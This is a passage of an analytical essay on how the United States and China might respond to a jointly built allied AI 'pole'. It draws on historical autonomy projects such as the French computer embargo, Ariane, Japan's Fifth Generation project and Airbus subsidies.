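# How the United States and China would probably react to an allied AI pole: evidence from past autonomy projects

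## What an allied AI pole is, and the ways a superpower can respond to one

An allied AI pole is a group of US-allied middle powers that jointly builds and controls advanced artificial intelligence (AI) outside American and Chinese control. A middle power is a state other than the United States and China with substantial economic and technical weight, such as Japan, South Korea, Canada, the United Kingdom or one of the larger members of the European Union (EU). No such pole exists yet, but researchers and commentators have proposed several. The US government strengthened their case in June 2026 when it briefly cut off foreign access to the best models of the American developer Anthropic.

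Allies of the United States have built their own technology, including computers, airliners and navigation satellites, when they could have bought it from American suppliers. Washington's and Beijing's reactions to these autonomy projects are the nearest thing to evidence of how the two superpowers would treat a joint AI effort.

Dye (2026), in *The Chances for a "Middle Powers" Strategic Alignment Don't Look Good*, points out that France and the UK do not embrace the label "middle power" and that India and Brazil aspire to something grander. Dye doubts that a coalition stretching from Europe to India, Brazil and the Gulf monarchies has enough shared belief to hold together. An allied pole is a narrower group, made up of Europe, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and similar countries. Most of these countries rely on the United States for part of their defence, so an American objection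 would weigh more with them than with non-aligned states.

### What counts as a pole

The proposals differ in what the members would build. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership to train frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. It argues that training a model costs the same however many countries use the result, so countries save by sharing the expense. Running costs rise with use, and each country can pay for its own. An article in the Taipei Times (2025) calls for an "Airbus for AI", a public-private international laboratory that would train open-source base models and give them away as infrastructure. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes a more modest proposal, that Europe, Japan and South Korea concentrate on AI for power grids, hospitals, railways, ports and sensitive manufacturing,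 where buyers may care more about who operates a system than about its price.

Each design would conflict with different American or Chinese interests. A frontier model would compete with the leading American laboratories and have military uses. Free base models would compete with the cheap open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) that Chinese developers release. Industrial AI would compete with China in robotics, where China is strong. China accounted for 54% of the world's industrial-robot installations in 2024, according to figures that Brookings cites.

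Unlike an allied AI pole, a national model is paid for and controlled by one country. South Korea supports several domestic consortia that compete to build Korean models. Noetra, a Japanese venture with investment from 44 companies and organisations, is developing models for robots and factories. Abecassis and colleagues judge that such national projects are expensive for each country and likely to stay behind the frontier, and researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) call total self-reliance in AI an illusion. A superpower can also deal with national projects one at a time.

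A joint regulator sets rules for systems that others build. Brookings acknowledges that the EU has changed how large American companies behave by setting conditions on access to its market. But a regulator does not train models, and its members still depend on foreign suppliers. A coalition led by Washington, such as the supply-chain group Pax Silica, adds to allied capacity, but the US government shapes the terms.

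Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists four strategies for middle powers: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other states, or hedge by using AI from several countries. An allied AI pole is a strong form of shared sovereignty. The opposite strategy is alignment, which Chatham House describes as committing fully to one superpower's technology in exchange for guaranteed access and lower costs.

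Independence comes in degrees. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia. Those chips fall under US export controls, which require a government licence before listed goods, software or services go to foreigners. A pole could own its models and data centres and still need American permission for its next shipment of processors. "Outside American control" therefore has to mean that no American official decides what the pole trains or whom it serves, even if the pole uses American parts.

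### The difference in scale

American companies spend far more on computing than any group of allies has proposed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, added up the 2026 capital-spending plans of five firms and got a total of as much as $828 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI. Brookings, which counted Oracle instead of SpaceX, put the total above $700 billion. Much, but not all, of this money pays for AI infrastructure.

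The EU's largest comparable effort is a tender for up to seven AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running models. Up to €10 billion in EU and national money should attract at least €20 billion from private investors, for a total of about €30 billion ($35 billion). According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the four biggest American spenders laid out over $210 billion between July and September 2026 alone, about six times the gigafactory total.

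Most of the European public money is also uncertain. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the firm EU commitment at around €1 billion, which member states should match. Most of the public money has to come from the EU budget that begins in 2028, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) by EuroHPC JU, the EU body that runs the tender. In November, EuroHPC JU moved one of the two deadlines to February 2027 to give governments time to commit funds.

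The gigafactories would supply a pole with computing power, but they would not be a pole themselves. Consortia of companies will build and run them, and governments will buy computing time. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes one bidder, which includes Nokia and Telia and would link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden into a single facility. This arrangement does not commit the governments to train a model together.

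Spending totals exaggerate the obstacle in one respect, because American firms buy chips to serve customers as well as to train models, and a pole could choose to serve few customers. Abecassis and colleagues projected in 2025 that the leading computing cluster of 2028 would cost about $20.6 billion, and the leading training run $6.6 billion. On those numbers, €30 billion would pay for such a cluster if it were all spent at one site, but EuroHPC JU expects to spread the sites over at least seven countries. A pole of this size could not outspend the American industry, but it could give its members an alternative supplier, and a superpower might object to that even if it did not see the pole's models as a threat.

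### Four responses and the evidence for each

A superpower can obstruct an autonomy project, accelerate its own work, bandwagon or negotiate. These words overlap in ordinary speech, so each response needs a test to distinguish it from the others.

| Response | What the superpower does | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruct | Tries to stop, delay or shrink the project by denial, threats or diplomatic pressure | A refused export licence, a tariff threat or a warning to members, with a record that ties it to the project |
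| Accelerate | Spends more, moves faster or releases better products because the project exists | A budget or schedule that changed after the project appeared, and documents that give the project as a reason |
| Bandwagon | Joins, funds, buys from or adopts the project | Money paid in, a request for membership, a purchase contract, use of the project's standards |
| Negotiate | Accepts that the project will exist and bargains over its terms | Formal talks, an agreed text, concessions on both sides |

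Acceleration is the hardest of these to establish, because both superpowers are already moving fast. According to Fitzgerald's figures, the four largest American spenders raised their combined plans for 2026 from about $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October. If a group of allies had announced a joint laboratory in February, an observer could easily have credited it with the increase. Timing alone is therefore not proof, and someone in the government or the company has to have cited the project as a reason.

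A government bandwagons with an allied project when it puts in public money, seeks a seat, or adopts the project's product for its own use. Nvidia will sell processors to almost any allied project with money, so its sales are little evidence of American policy.

A superpower can obstruct an allied AI pole as well as accelerate, bandwagon or negotiate, though some versions of the question omit obstruction. The other three responses assume that the project survives long enough to be worth racing, joining or bargaining with. But an AI pole would need foreign chips from its first day, and a government that controls the supply can act before there is anything to join. Obstruction can also be part of how a bargain starts, since a threat to withhold a component may be either an attempt to end the project or an opening bid over its terms, and for some months the two can look the same.

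One government may respond in several of these ways, in turn or at the same time. In 2025 the United States imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20 chips for China and later reversed it. Departments also have different priorities. A defence ministry may worry about secrets while a trade ministry worries about market share, and domestic companies may be selling to the project that their government opposes. A single label for "the American response" will usually be wrong for part of the period. The order of the responses and the reason for each change are more informative.

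### Balancing, bandwagoning and wedges

Scholars of international relations have long argued over whether states balance (side against a strong or dangerous power) or bandwagon (side with it). *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) summarises the best-known answer, from Stephen Walt, which is that states usually balance, and do so against threats rather than power alone. In Walt's account, the size of a threat depends on a state's total power, its proximity, its offensive capability and how aggressive its intentions look.

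Middle powers that build a pole would be balancing, mildly, against dependence on two stronger states. Applied to the pole, Walt's four measures also suggest how those states might see it. Washington would see it as weak and friendly, and would have little reason to oppose it on security grounds unless American officials expected its technology to reach an adversary. Beijing could see the same pole as an addition to the American camp or as a split within it, and which view it took would matter more than how many chips the pole had.

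Walt used "bandwagoning" to mean giving in to a threat, and found it rare. Schweller objected to this definition and returned to the common meaning, joining in the hope of gain, which he argued is far more widespread. In his account, states balance to avoid losses and bandwagon to get something they do not have. Only Schweller's sense fits a superpower that joins its allies' project, because the United States would be seeking contracts, a say over standards or access to the results, rather than surrendering to a European laboratory.

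Other critics of Walt explained alignment by domestic politics. Schweller thought Walt had answered most of them. The critics' argument is stronger when sales are at stake, because a large exporter can press its own government for a response that no foreign threat would explain.

Parent and Rosato (2015) find in *Balancing in Neorealism* that over the past two centuries great powers have typically avoided balancing through alliances, but have consistently armed themselves and imitated their rivals' military advances. If this pattern holds for AI, a superpower facing a serious new competitor would mostly spend at home to accelerate its own development. However, the finding concerns military rivals, and for Washington an allied pole would be at most a commercial competitor.

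A wedge strategy is an attempt to divide a coalition or prevent it from forming. The concept helps explain how a strong state breaks up a coalition of weaker ones, about which balancing and bandwagoning explain little. The political scientist Timothy Crawford developed it in *Wedge Strategy, Balancing, and the Deviant Case of Spain, 1940–41* and later work. In that paper, Crawford argues that a British wedge was a necessary cause of Spain's wartime alignment, in which Spain leaned towards Germany but stayed out of the war. *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (Crawford 2011) describes the main technique as selective accommodation, in which a state makes concessions to one actual or possible member of a hostile group to detach it. Britain tried this with Italy in the late 1930s, but Italy joined Germany anyway. Germany tried it with the Soviet Union in 1939, and the bargain lasted until Germany broke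 it in 1941.

Scholars disagree about whether rewards or threats work better for splitting an opposing alliance. Crawford (2022), in *The Power to Divide*, argues that states do best when they credibly accommodate their enemies' allies, and that coercion tends to push the targets together. Yasuhiro Izumikawa replies that there are many historical cases of coercive wedges. He argues that states prefer to offer rewards but turn to coercion when they perceive a grave threat. There is also reason for caution about rewards, since Schweller reports that Walt found little support for the idea that states choose their allies to obtain economic or military aid.

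The concept of a wedge strategy applies to friends as well as enemies. Analysts already use it for Chinese and Russian efforts to weaken American alliances, and *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (Lee 2022) summarises a panel on those efforts. In the case of an AI pole, Washington could offer one member early access to American models, and Beijing could offer another a larger market for its machinery. Such offers look generous, so they have to be classified by the conditions attached. Help for the whole project is bandwagoning or part of a negotiation, but an offer to one member on condition that it stays out is obstruction.

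### What past cases can and cannot show

There have been few autonomy projects of any size, and the ones people remember are unlikely to be typical. Brookings compares Airbus, the European aircraft maker, with Gaia-X, a European attempt at a shared cloud and data system. Airbus had a company, a balance sheet and binding orders from airlines, while Gaia-X had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one party was responsible for. The comparison is useful, but the two differ in so many ways that it cannot show which difference decided the outcome. Dye relies on a single parallel, the Non-Aligned Movement of the Cold War, whose members shared an experience of colonial rule that today's middle powers do not.

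The well-known autonomy projects are a biased sample in two ways. Projects that ended early because a supplier withheld a part may have left little trace, which makes superpowers look more tolerant than they were. Disputes were widely recorded, while officials who did not react left no file, which makes superpowers look more obstructive than they were. We therefore cannot use the known cases to calculate a percentage chance that Washington would obstruct an AI pole.

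A larger sample would not remove the difficulty. Walt surveyed alliances across the Middle East and Southwest Asia, and Schweller could still dispute his result by changing one definition. Crawford's 2011 argument uses two cases to show how a wedge works, but two are too few to establish how often it does.

A government's motives are also hard to establish. Historians learn them mainly from government documents, which may stay secret for decades and which officials wrote with an audience in mind. For recent cases, there are public statements, leaks and press reports, but a minister who cites security may be protecting an exporter. It is safer to rely on what a government did, and to check its explanation against the timing of the action and the alternatives it had.

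Within these limits a case can still do useful work. It can show that a government had a certain tool and was willing to use it on an ally, and it can refute any claim that superpowers always or never behave in some way. Comparison is easier with the same four questions for each project:

- What was threatened? A military secret, an export market and political influence call for different remedies, and an ally can remove some of these worries without giving up the project.
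- What leverage did the superpower have? It may have controlled a component, a market or a security guarantee. Leverage that the allies could replace within a few years differs from leverage they could not.
- What did it do first? The first move shows what officials wanted before they knew whether the project would succeed.
- What changed its mind? The cause might be a technical concession, proof that the project would go ahead regardless, pressure from companies at home, or a new government. If the position never changed, the reason for that matters as much.

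## American responses to allied computers, satellites and AI, 1964 to 1992

### The French computer embargo and Plan Calcul

France tested an atomic bomb in 1960, then began building warheads and missiles under national command, outside NATO's plans. In April 1964 the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) ordered departments to keep American equipment and know-how out of that programme. The order covered both private sales and help between governments if they would significantly affect the timing, quality or cost of French nuclear weapons, or would mark the United States as a major supplier. Officials could otherwise cooperate with France.

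Weapons designers use large computers to simulate explosions, and the fastest machines of the time came from American companies. In late 1964 the United States had yet to decide whether to allow two computer sales to France. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, Dean Rusk compared them with a French request for 63 kilograms of uranium-235. He wanted to approve the uranium because a 1959 agreement covered it and a refusal would greatly offend the French politically while hardly hindering them technically. No agreement covered the computers. Rusk thought the main question was whether refusing them would slow the French enough to justify interfering with private trade, and he asked for more time.

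The US government decided to refuse. Henry Fowler, the US treasury secretary, and Michel Debré, the French finance minister, later confirmed in an exchange of letters that France could not have advanced American computers for designing nuclear weapons. Fowler cited the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which France had not signed. A decade later, in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, the White House and State Department advisers Lodal and Sonnenfeldt saw little basis for reading the treaty as barring such computers. They thought the 1964 order was a stronger justification.

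The ban lasted about twelve years, and companies helped end it. In 1974 American officials advised IBM not to pursue a sale to the French weapons laboratory. That year Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, told the French that Washington would sympathetically consider a request for a Control Data CDC 7600. France ordered one. IBM found out in 1975 and protested to the State Department. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt proposed approving one large computer and letting France choose the supplier, which would avoid a quarrel between the government and IBM. Kissinger rejected the proposal.

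By May 1976 Kissinger had changed his position. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, he asked for an exception to the 1964 order, arguing that the French programme was now too advanced for a refusal to achieve much. He argued that a refusal might slow it somewhat, but would offend France and could reverse its move towards military cooperation and underground testing. He also wanted to delay telling France about the approval until President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing had held satisfactory talks in Washington, hoping for French help with tighter rules on nuclear exports. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had doubted that one computer could win so much from France. On 17 May, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Gerald Ford told Giscard that there was still a problem with IBM to sort out "but I have made the decision".

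Washington therefore obstructed France at first, then negotiated because the French had made progress. Although the embargo had made the French bomb more expensive, France exploded a thermonuclear device in 1968, eight years before Ford's decision.

The embargo targeted a weapon, not the French computer industry. President Charles de Gaulle's government launched Plan Calcul, a programme to build that industry, in 1966. The grievances behind it included the embargo and the 1964 takeover of Machines Bull, the leading French computer maker, by the American company General Electric. The government arranged a merger of smaller firms into a new company, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), and founded a research institute. CII sold mostly medium-sized computers to ministries and industry, and built its first large model under licence from an American firm. According to Kuo's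 *Plan Calcul* (2022), the state had wanted a normal industrial business but ended up as CII's funder, entrepreneur and customer.

CII never supplied the machine that Washington had withheld. When Kissinger considered in 1976 how the French laboratory would cope with another refusal, he described linking several smaller American computers that it already owned. After ten years of spending, France had a computer company, but the laboratory still depended on American computers. An AI pole could likewise spend for years and still depend on American processors.

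CII, Siemens of West Germany and Philips of the Netherlands formed Unidata in 1973 as a European venture to sell a single range of compatible computers, with each company building different sizes. It collapsed in 1975 because Siemens and Philips could not sustain it after the French government merged CII with Honeywell-Bull, the American-controlled successor to Machines Bull. CII depended on subsidies, and one of its main French shareholders, the Compagnie Générale d'Électricité, disliked the alliance with Siemens, which competed with its other businesses. Giscard's new government preferred a partner that already had customers.

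France left the coalition for a better offer from an outside company, and French motives explain that choice well enough without any plan in Washington. The result still resembles that of a successful wedge strategy.

### Symphonie and the Ariane rocket

American policy on European rockets and satellites was less consistent, because officials wanted to discourage some kinds of project and encourage others. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson approved a directive against helping other countries to develop communications satellites that might compete with Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Comsat, the American member, began with 61% of Intelsat's shares and an effective veto. By 1972 the United States provided 52% of Intelsat's capital and received 92% of its spending.

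Yet in 1966 Johnson also approved help for the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), which was trying to build a rocket. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, hoped that civilian space work would draw foreign engineers and money away from nuclear missiles. ELDO's planned upper stages used liquid fuel, while French missiles used solid fuel, so success with the stages would do little for the missiles. The offer therefore counts as bandwagoning with one project to slow another. The help also had limits, since NASA avoided ELDO's requests for comments on its most powerful upper stages.

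France and West Germany were meanwhile building Symphonie, a pair of communications satellites, and in 1968 they asked NASA to launch them. NASA agreed, for a fee, if both sides accepted that the satellites were experimental. Any later operational service would have to comply with Intelsat's rules. Symphonie's directors took this as a refusal to launch a commercial system.

Talks over the next four years did little to reassure the Europeans. A chapter in NASA's *Beyond the Ionosphere* describes the dispute over Intelsat's voting rule for regional satellites. In October 1970 the State Department wrote that the United States would launch a European satellite unless Intelsat found against it, which the Europeans understood to require a two-thirds vote. In February 1971 the department changed its position so that Europe would need two-thirds in favour. Comsat and American aerospace companies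 had pressed for the change. NASA's acting administrator, George Low, warned that it could end European interest in joining the programmes planned to follow the Apollo Moon landings.

In 1969 NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, invited Europeans to help build the Space Shuttle and a space station. He had told President Richard Nixon that Europe would have money for this if it gave up its "trouble-plagued and obsolescent" launchers. The Americans wanted Europe to pay at least 10% of the Shuttle's development cost, about $1 billion, and the chief European negotiator observed that a European launcher would cost about the same. An offer of partnership could therefore have stopped the European rocket more surely than a refusal. But in September 1971 Washington dropped any link between joining the Shuttle programme and buying launches.

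The United States bargained over the use of the Franco-German Symphonie satellites instead of blocking their launch. The satellites flew on American rockets in December 1974 and August 1975. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* describes a contract that allowed experimental and humanitarian use but not commercial use. In a June 1974 agreement, France and West Germany confirmed that the satellites were experimental and promised to follow Intelsat's decisions if they ever became operational.

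*The genesis of Ariane 1*, a history from the rocket company ArianeGroup, presents this "draconian non-compete clause" as the impetus for Ariane, the European launcher. André Lebeau, a former head of the French space agency, went further and wrote that Europe would never have approved Ariane if the Americans had sold the two Symphonie launches without special conditions. ArianeGroup and Lebeau both had a stake in the story, but Lebeau also knew how narrowly the decision had passed.

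Ministers from ten countries approved Ariane on 31 July 1973, almost a year before the final Symphonie agreement, so they can only have been reacting to the earlier conditions. Europe had also been trying to build a rocket since the early 1960s, and France and Belgium supported one throughout. The failure of ELDO's Europa II in 1971 and its cancellation in April 1973 opened the way for a new design. Venditti (2019) attributes the earlier failures to tangled industrial, financial and political demands from the member states, and describes how officials, scientists and companies came to see the gains from a common programme.

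The vote approved a package in which West Germany got Spacelab, a laboratory to fly on the American Shuttle, Britain got a maritime communications satellite, and France got its rocket, Ariane. The American conditions had protected Intelsat from Symphonie, but they also gave French advocates a good argument for sceptical partners, perhaps a decisive one in so close a negotiation. They did not create the wish for a launcher or pay for it. Ariane first flew in 1979, competed with American rockets, and by the mid-1990s had most of the world's commercial launch market.

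### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project is the nearest precedent for an allied AI programme, because a US ally publicly set out to lead in artificial intelligence. Unlike an allied pole, it had one government funder and drew most of its staff from eight Japanese electronics companies. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented the plan at a Tokyo conference in October 1981. A new institute, ICOT, began work in 1982 under Kazuhiro Fuchi.

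The first four generations of computers had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then very dense chips, and the fifth was meant to reason. ICOT planned to build a machine with about 1,000 processors that would work through chains of logical deductions in parallel, drawing on large stores of knowledge. Its designers aimed for 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second. Users would eventually talk to a computer in plain language. MITI ran a separate project for conventional supercomputers, which did fast arithmetic for science and engineering.

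American AI researchers recognised Japan's Fifth Generation computer project as a bid for independence. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) that many people, some of them Japanese, thought Japan had relied too much on imported science and technology, and he described the project as one attempt to change that. In the book under review, the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck were much more alarmed and urged the United States to respond with a national effort.

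MITI had spent about ¥54 billion, roughly $400 million, on the project by 1992. ICOT built working parallel computers, the largest with 512 processors, and an operating system and programming languages for them. The machines reached the lower part of ICOT's target range for inference speed, by its own measure. But they could not understand ordinary speech or reason about the world, as early publicity had suggested they would, and they had few uses outside research. Cheap general-purpose workstations had improved so fast that special hardware for logic no longer offered much advantage. Japanese companies did not turn the machines into products, and in 1992 ICOT gave its software away.

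Americans had reacted long before these results were known. William Norris, the head of Control Data, gathered computer and chip executives in February 1982 to discuss shared research. Their consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), opened in Austin, Texas, in 1983 under Bobby Ray Inman, a retired admiral and former deputy director of the CIA. Its member companies, which did not include IBM, paid for joint work on chip packaging, software, computer-aided design and advanced computer architecture, including AI.

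The government's main contribution was the Strategic Computing Initiative, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA published the plan in October 1983 and expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years. A news report by Schwartz put the budget at $50 million for fiscal year 1984 and $95 million for 1985. *Computer technology*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of the programme's history, puts the total cost at about $1 billion over ten years. That was more than twice what MITI spent. DARPA funded new chips, parallel computers and three military applications: an assistant for fighter pilots, battle-management software for the Navy and a driverless vehicle for the Army.

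Congress also eased antitrust law for joint research. Companies that pooled research had worried that a court might treat their cooperation as a conspiracy against competition and award triple damages. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 required courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against its harm to competition. Ventures that notified the government in advance would owe only actual damages if they lost a case.

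The United States also took some part in ICOT's work. ICOT published its research and received foreign researchers, and the US National Science Foundation had an arrangement to send Americans there. This participation was very small compared with Strategic Computing.

### Cause or argument

Several writers treat the American programmes as a direct response to Japan. Garvey (2020), in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, argues that Japan's 1981 announcement started a global AI arms race that lasted more than a decade. Donahue, in *The Next Generation Computer*, describes the United States as following suit with Strategic Computing. *Project START* lists MCC as a response, along with Britain's Alvey programme and the European Community's ESPRIT. The order of events fits, and coincidence is less likely because Britain and the European Community also began similar work within about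 two years of the announcement.

Of the three American measures, the antitrust change has the weakest link to the Fifth Generation. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter's administration promised clearer rules for joint research as part of a review of lagging American innovation, and in November 1980 the Justice Department published a guide explaining how companies could cooperate lawfully. Both steps came before the Tokyo conference, though competition from Japan later helped the 1984 act through Congress. MCC was already at work when the act passed.

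MCC was a response to Japanese competition more broadly. Norris had argued for shared research for years but had struggled to interest other executives. By 1982 they had seen Japanese companies gain on them in memory chips after a joint research programme that MITI organised in the late 1970s. The Fifth Generation raised the possibility that the same might happen in computers. It probably helped Norris bring the executives together, though they would have worried about Japanese chips anyway.

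Strategic Computing is the hardest case to judge. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) opens by justifying the programme by "certain critical problems in defense" and by recent advances in AI, computer science and microelectronics. DARPA had paid for AI research since the 1960s. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, wanted a large expansion for reasons of his own, chiefly to combine separate lines of research into usable machines. The defence budget was also growing quickly under President Ronald Reagan. DARPA also did not copy the Japanese design. It supported many kinds of parallel computer instead of basing the programme on logic programming, as ICOT had.

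A military agency would be expected to give military reasons, so DARPA's wording does not settle the matter. Robert Cooper, Kahn's director, had to sell the plan to the Pentagon and Congress. Both were already worried about Japan, and the Fifth Generation gave them a specific project with a ten-year deadline to worry about. DARPA would most likely have sought more money for AI in any case, but Japan's project probably helped it get a larger sum sooner. The size of that effect is unknown because we cannot observe what would have happened in 1983 without the Fifth Generation.

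On this reading, the United States accelerated its own programmes partly because of Japan. Officials and executives reacted to Japan's announcement without waiting to learn whether logic machines would work, and their programmes continued after the machines mostly proved unsuccessful. Washington made no comparable effort to stop ICOT. The institute had no product to shut out of the American market, and Japanese companies could make their own chips, so restricting exports, as Washington had done to the French laboratory, would have achieved little.

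### Trade pressure on Japanese chips and software

The United States treated Japan's commercial electronics more harshly in the same years. Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips by the mid-1980s, and most American producers left that business. In June 1985 the American chip industry filed a complaint accusing Japan of keeping foreign chips out of its market. It filed under Section 301, which lets the US government investigate foreign trade practices and retaliate. Individual companies brought separate cases against dumping, the sale of exports below a fair price.

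The United States and Japan settled in September 1986. Japan agreed to stop its companies from dumping chips in the United States and other countries, and to help foreign suppliers sell more in Japan. A side letter, secret at the time, recorded the American industry's expectation of a 20% share of the Japanese market within five years. In return, the United States suspended the dumping cases and the Section 301 complaint.

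Seven months later Reagan judged that Japan had not kept its side of the agreement. In April 1987 the United States imposed 100% tariffs on about $300 million worth of Japanese goods, including some personal computers, colour televisions and power tools. The tariffs fell mainly on finished goods that Americans could buy elsewhere, rather than on chips, because American computer makers needed Japanese chips. Reagan lifted some of the tariffs within the year as dumping declined, and the rest stayed until a new agreement in 1991 made the 20% figure public. Foreign companies reached 20% at the end of 1992.

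In these negotiations, Washington threatened to restrict access to the American market. Japan kept its chip industry but had to accept limits on pricing and a target for imports. Washington also accelerated its own work on chips. In 1987 a Pentagon advisory board warned that American weapons would come to depend on foreign chips. Congress then agreed to contribute about $100 million a year to Sematech, a consortium for improving chip manufacturing, and member companies matched the money. Sematech is a clearer case of acceleration than Strategic Computing because the documents cite Japanese competition as the reason for it. However, the United States was reacting to lost sales rather than to a Japanese plan for independence.

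TRON came closer to such a plan. Ken Sakamura, a computer scientist at the University of Tokyo, started it in 1984 as a family of free, open designs for operating systems. An educational computing body backed by the Japanese government intended to make the personal computer version the standard in schools, which would have created a large protected market for an alternative to Microsoft's software. In spring 1989 the Office of the US Trade Representative listed TRON in its annual report on foreign trade barriers. The listing raised the possibility of sanctions under a stronger version of Section 301 that Congress had passed the year before.

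The school plan collapsed within months, and TRON never became an important system for personal computers. The complaint is a good example of obstruction by threat, since Washington left TRON off the list of priority cases it issued that May and never imposed a sanction. The complaint may not have been decisive, because NEC, the largest Japanese maker of personal computers, already had a successful business built on Microsoft's software and had resisted the change. Versions of TRON for embedded computers, such as those in cars and household appliances, drew no comparable objection and spread widely.

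The priority list did include supercomputers and satellites, on the grounds that Japanese public bodies favoured domestic suppliers. In 1990 Japan agreed to let foreign companies bid for its satellite purchases, except for research and development satellites. This was close to the distinction NASA had made for Symphonie between experimental satellites, which an ally could build as it liked, and commercial ones, where American companies wanted the business. Japan's telephone company NTT bought its next communications satellites from an American manufacturer.

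## Airbus: subsidy disputes from the 1970s to 2026

France and West Germany created Airbus in 1970 to build airliners that could compete with American ones. It is now the world's largest aircraft manufacturer and the most commercially successful autonomy project by American allies. The US government did little about Airbus in its early years. Later it challenged how European governments funded the company, using talks, cases at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and tariffs on European goods. The dispute was still ongoing in late 2026.

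### Why European governments paid

European companies built several good jets in the 1950s and 1960s, including the French Caravelle and the British Trident, but American makers supplied most of the world's airlines. A manufacturer spends heavily on an airliner for years before the first sale. Each aircraft becomes cheaper to build as workers gain experience, so a company that sells a few dozen has much higher costs per aircraft than one that sells hundreds. No European country's home market was large enough to close this gap alone. Governments also wanted skilled jobs and a civil business to support their military aircraft makers.

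France and West Germany agreed in 1969 to build the A300, a twin-engine wide-body airliner. Britain left the project that year, although a British company kept making the wings. Spain joined the consortium in 1971, and Britain became a full partner in 1979.

American companies did business with Airbus from the start. General Electric supplied the A300's engines. Eastern Air Lines borrowed four A300s for six months in 1977 and ordered 23 the next year, when Airbus badly needed customers. Any American measure against Airbus would therefore also have hurt some American companies.

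The governments supported Airbus mainly through launch aid, a loan towards the cost of developing a particular aircraft. The company repays it with interest through a levy on each aircraft it delivers. If the aircraft sells well, the government recovers its money and may keep collecting royalties, but if it sells badly, the repayments stop early and taxpayers bear the loss. A bank would charge a high interest rate for taking that risk, but the governments usually charged less.

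Governments' returns on their loans varied with sales. Britain got back more than it had lent for the A320, a single-aisle jet that sold in the thousands. The A380, a large double-decker, sold only 251. Germany had lent €942 million for it and had recovered about a third by 2019, when Airbus announced that production would end.

European governments argued that launch aid was not a subsidy because they expected full repayment. They added that American manufacturers received hidden support through military contracts. American officials replied that Airbus had bought its market share with public money.

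West Germany also gave its part of the consortium a guarantee against a fall in the dollar, the currency in which airlines buy aircraft. Gernot Klepper, an economist at the Kiel Institute of World Economics, estimated that the guarantee would cost about 240 million marks in 1990 if the dollar stayed below 1.80 marks. Unlike launch aid, which reduced the risk of designing an aircraft, the guarantee paid the company more for each aircraft it exported.

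### Krugman's two-firm example

In *Is Free Trade Passé?*, Krugman (1987) used a simplified contest between Boeing and Airbus to show how a subsidy could benefit the country that paid it. Each company decides whether to build a new airliner, and the market is big enough for only one to make a profit. The profits below are in arbitrary units.

| Who builds | Boeing's profit | Airbus's profit without a subsidy | Airbus's profit with a subsidy of 10 |
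|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Only Boeing | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Airbus | 0 | 100 | 110 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a subsidy, the company that commits first wins. If Boeing has already started, Airbus would lose 5 by building, so it stays out and Boeing earns 100.

Suppose European governments promise Airbus 10 if it builds. Airbus then earns 5 if Boeing also builds and 110 if Boeing does not. Both are better than the zero it gets by staying out, so it builds regardless of what Boeing does. Boeing expects this and withdraws, because it would lose 5 by competing. Europe spends 10 and Airbus earns 110, for a net gain of 100, which is the profit Boeing would have made.

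The example assumes that the governments know the profits in advance, that they commit the money before Boeing has invested too much to withdraw, and that Washington does not respond with a subsidy or a tariff. It also assumes that all the customers are in other countries, so neither side has to count what its own airlines and passengers gain or lose.

Small changes to the example can reverse the result. If Boeing could earn 5 in a shared market because it already had factories and loyal customers, it would keep building. Airbus would still enter and earn 5, but the subsidy would cost 10, so Europe would be 5 worse off. If Washington matched the subsidy in the original example, both companies would build and earn 5 each, but each government would pay 10, so each side would lose 5 overall. Airlines would gain because two sellers would compete for their orders.

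Krugman did not recommend the policy. He concluded that free trade remained a sensible rule of thumb because governments rarely know enough to choose the right industry and because companies would lobby for the money.

The real market was closer to the altered versions. Boeing stayed, and from the 1990s it and Airbus shared most of the world market for large jets. Two other American makers left. Lockheed decided in 1981 to stop making airliners, and Boeing absorbed McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Airbus took sales from both, but they had already hurt each other by building rival wide-bodies of similar size in the early 1970s. American engine makers earned money from Airbus throughout.

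Like Airbus, an allied AI pole would enter an industry with very high fixed costs and established leaders, so its supporters could make a similar argument for public money. Judging by Airbus, they should expect the leaders to stay in the market and customers to get most of the benefits.

### Bargaining over the limits of support, 1972 to 1992

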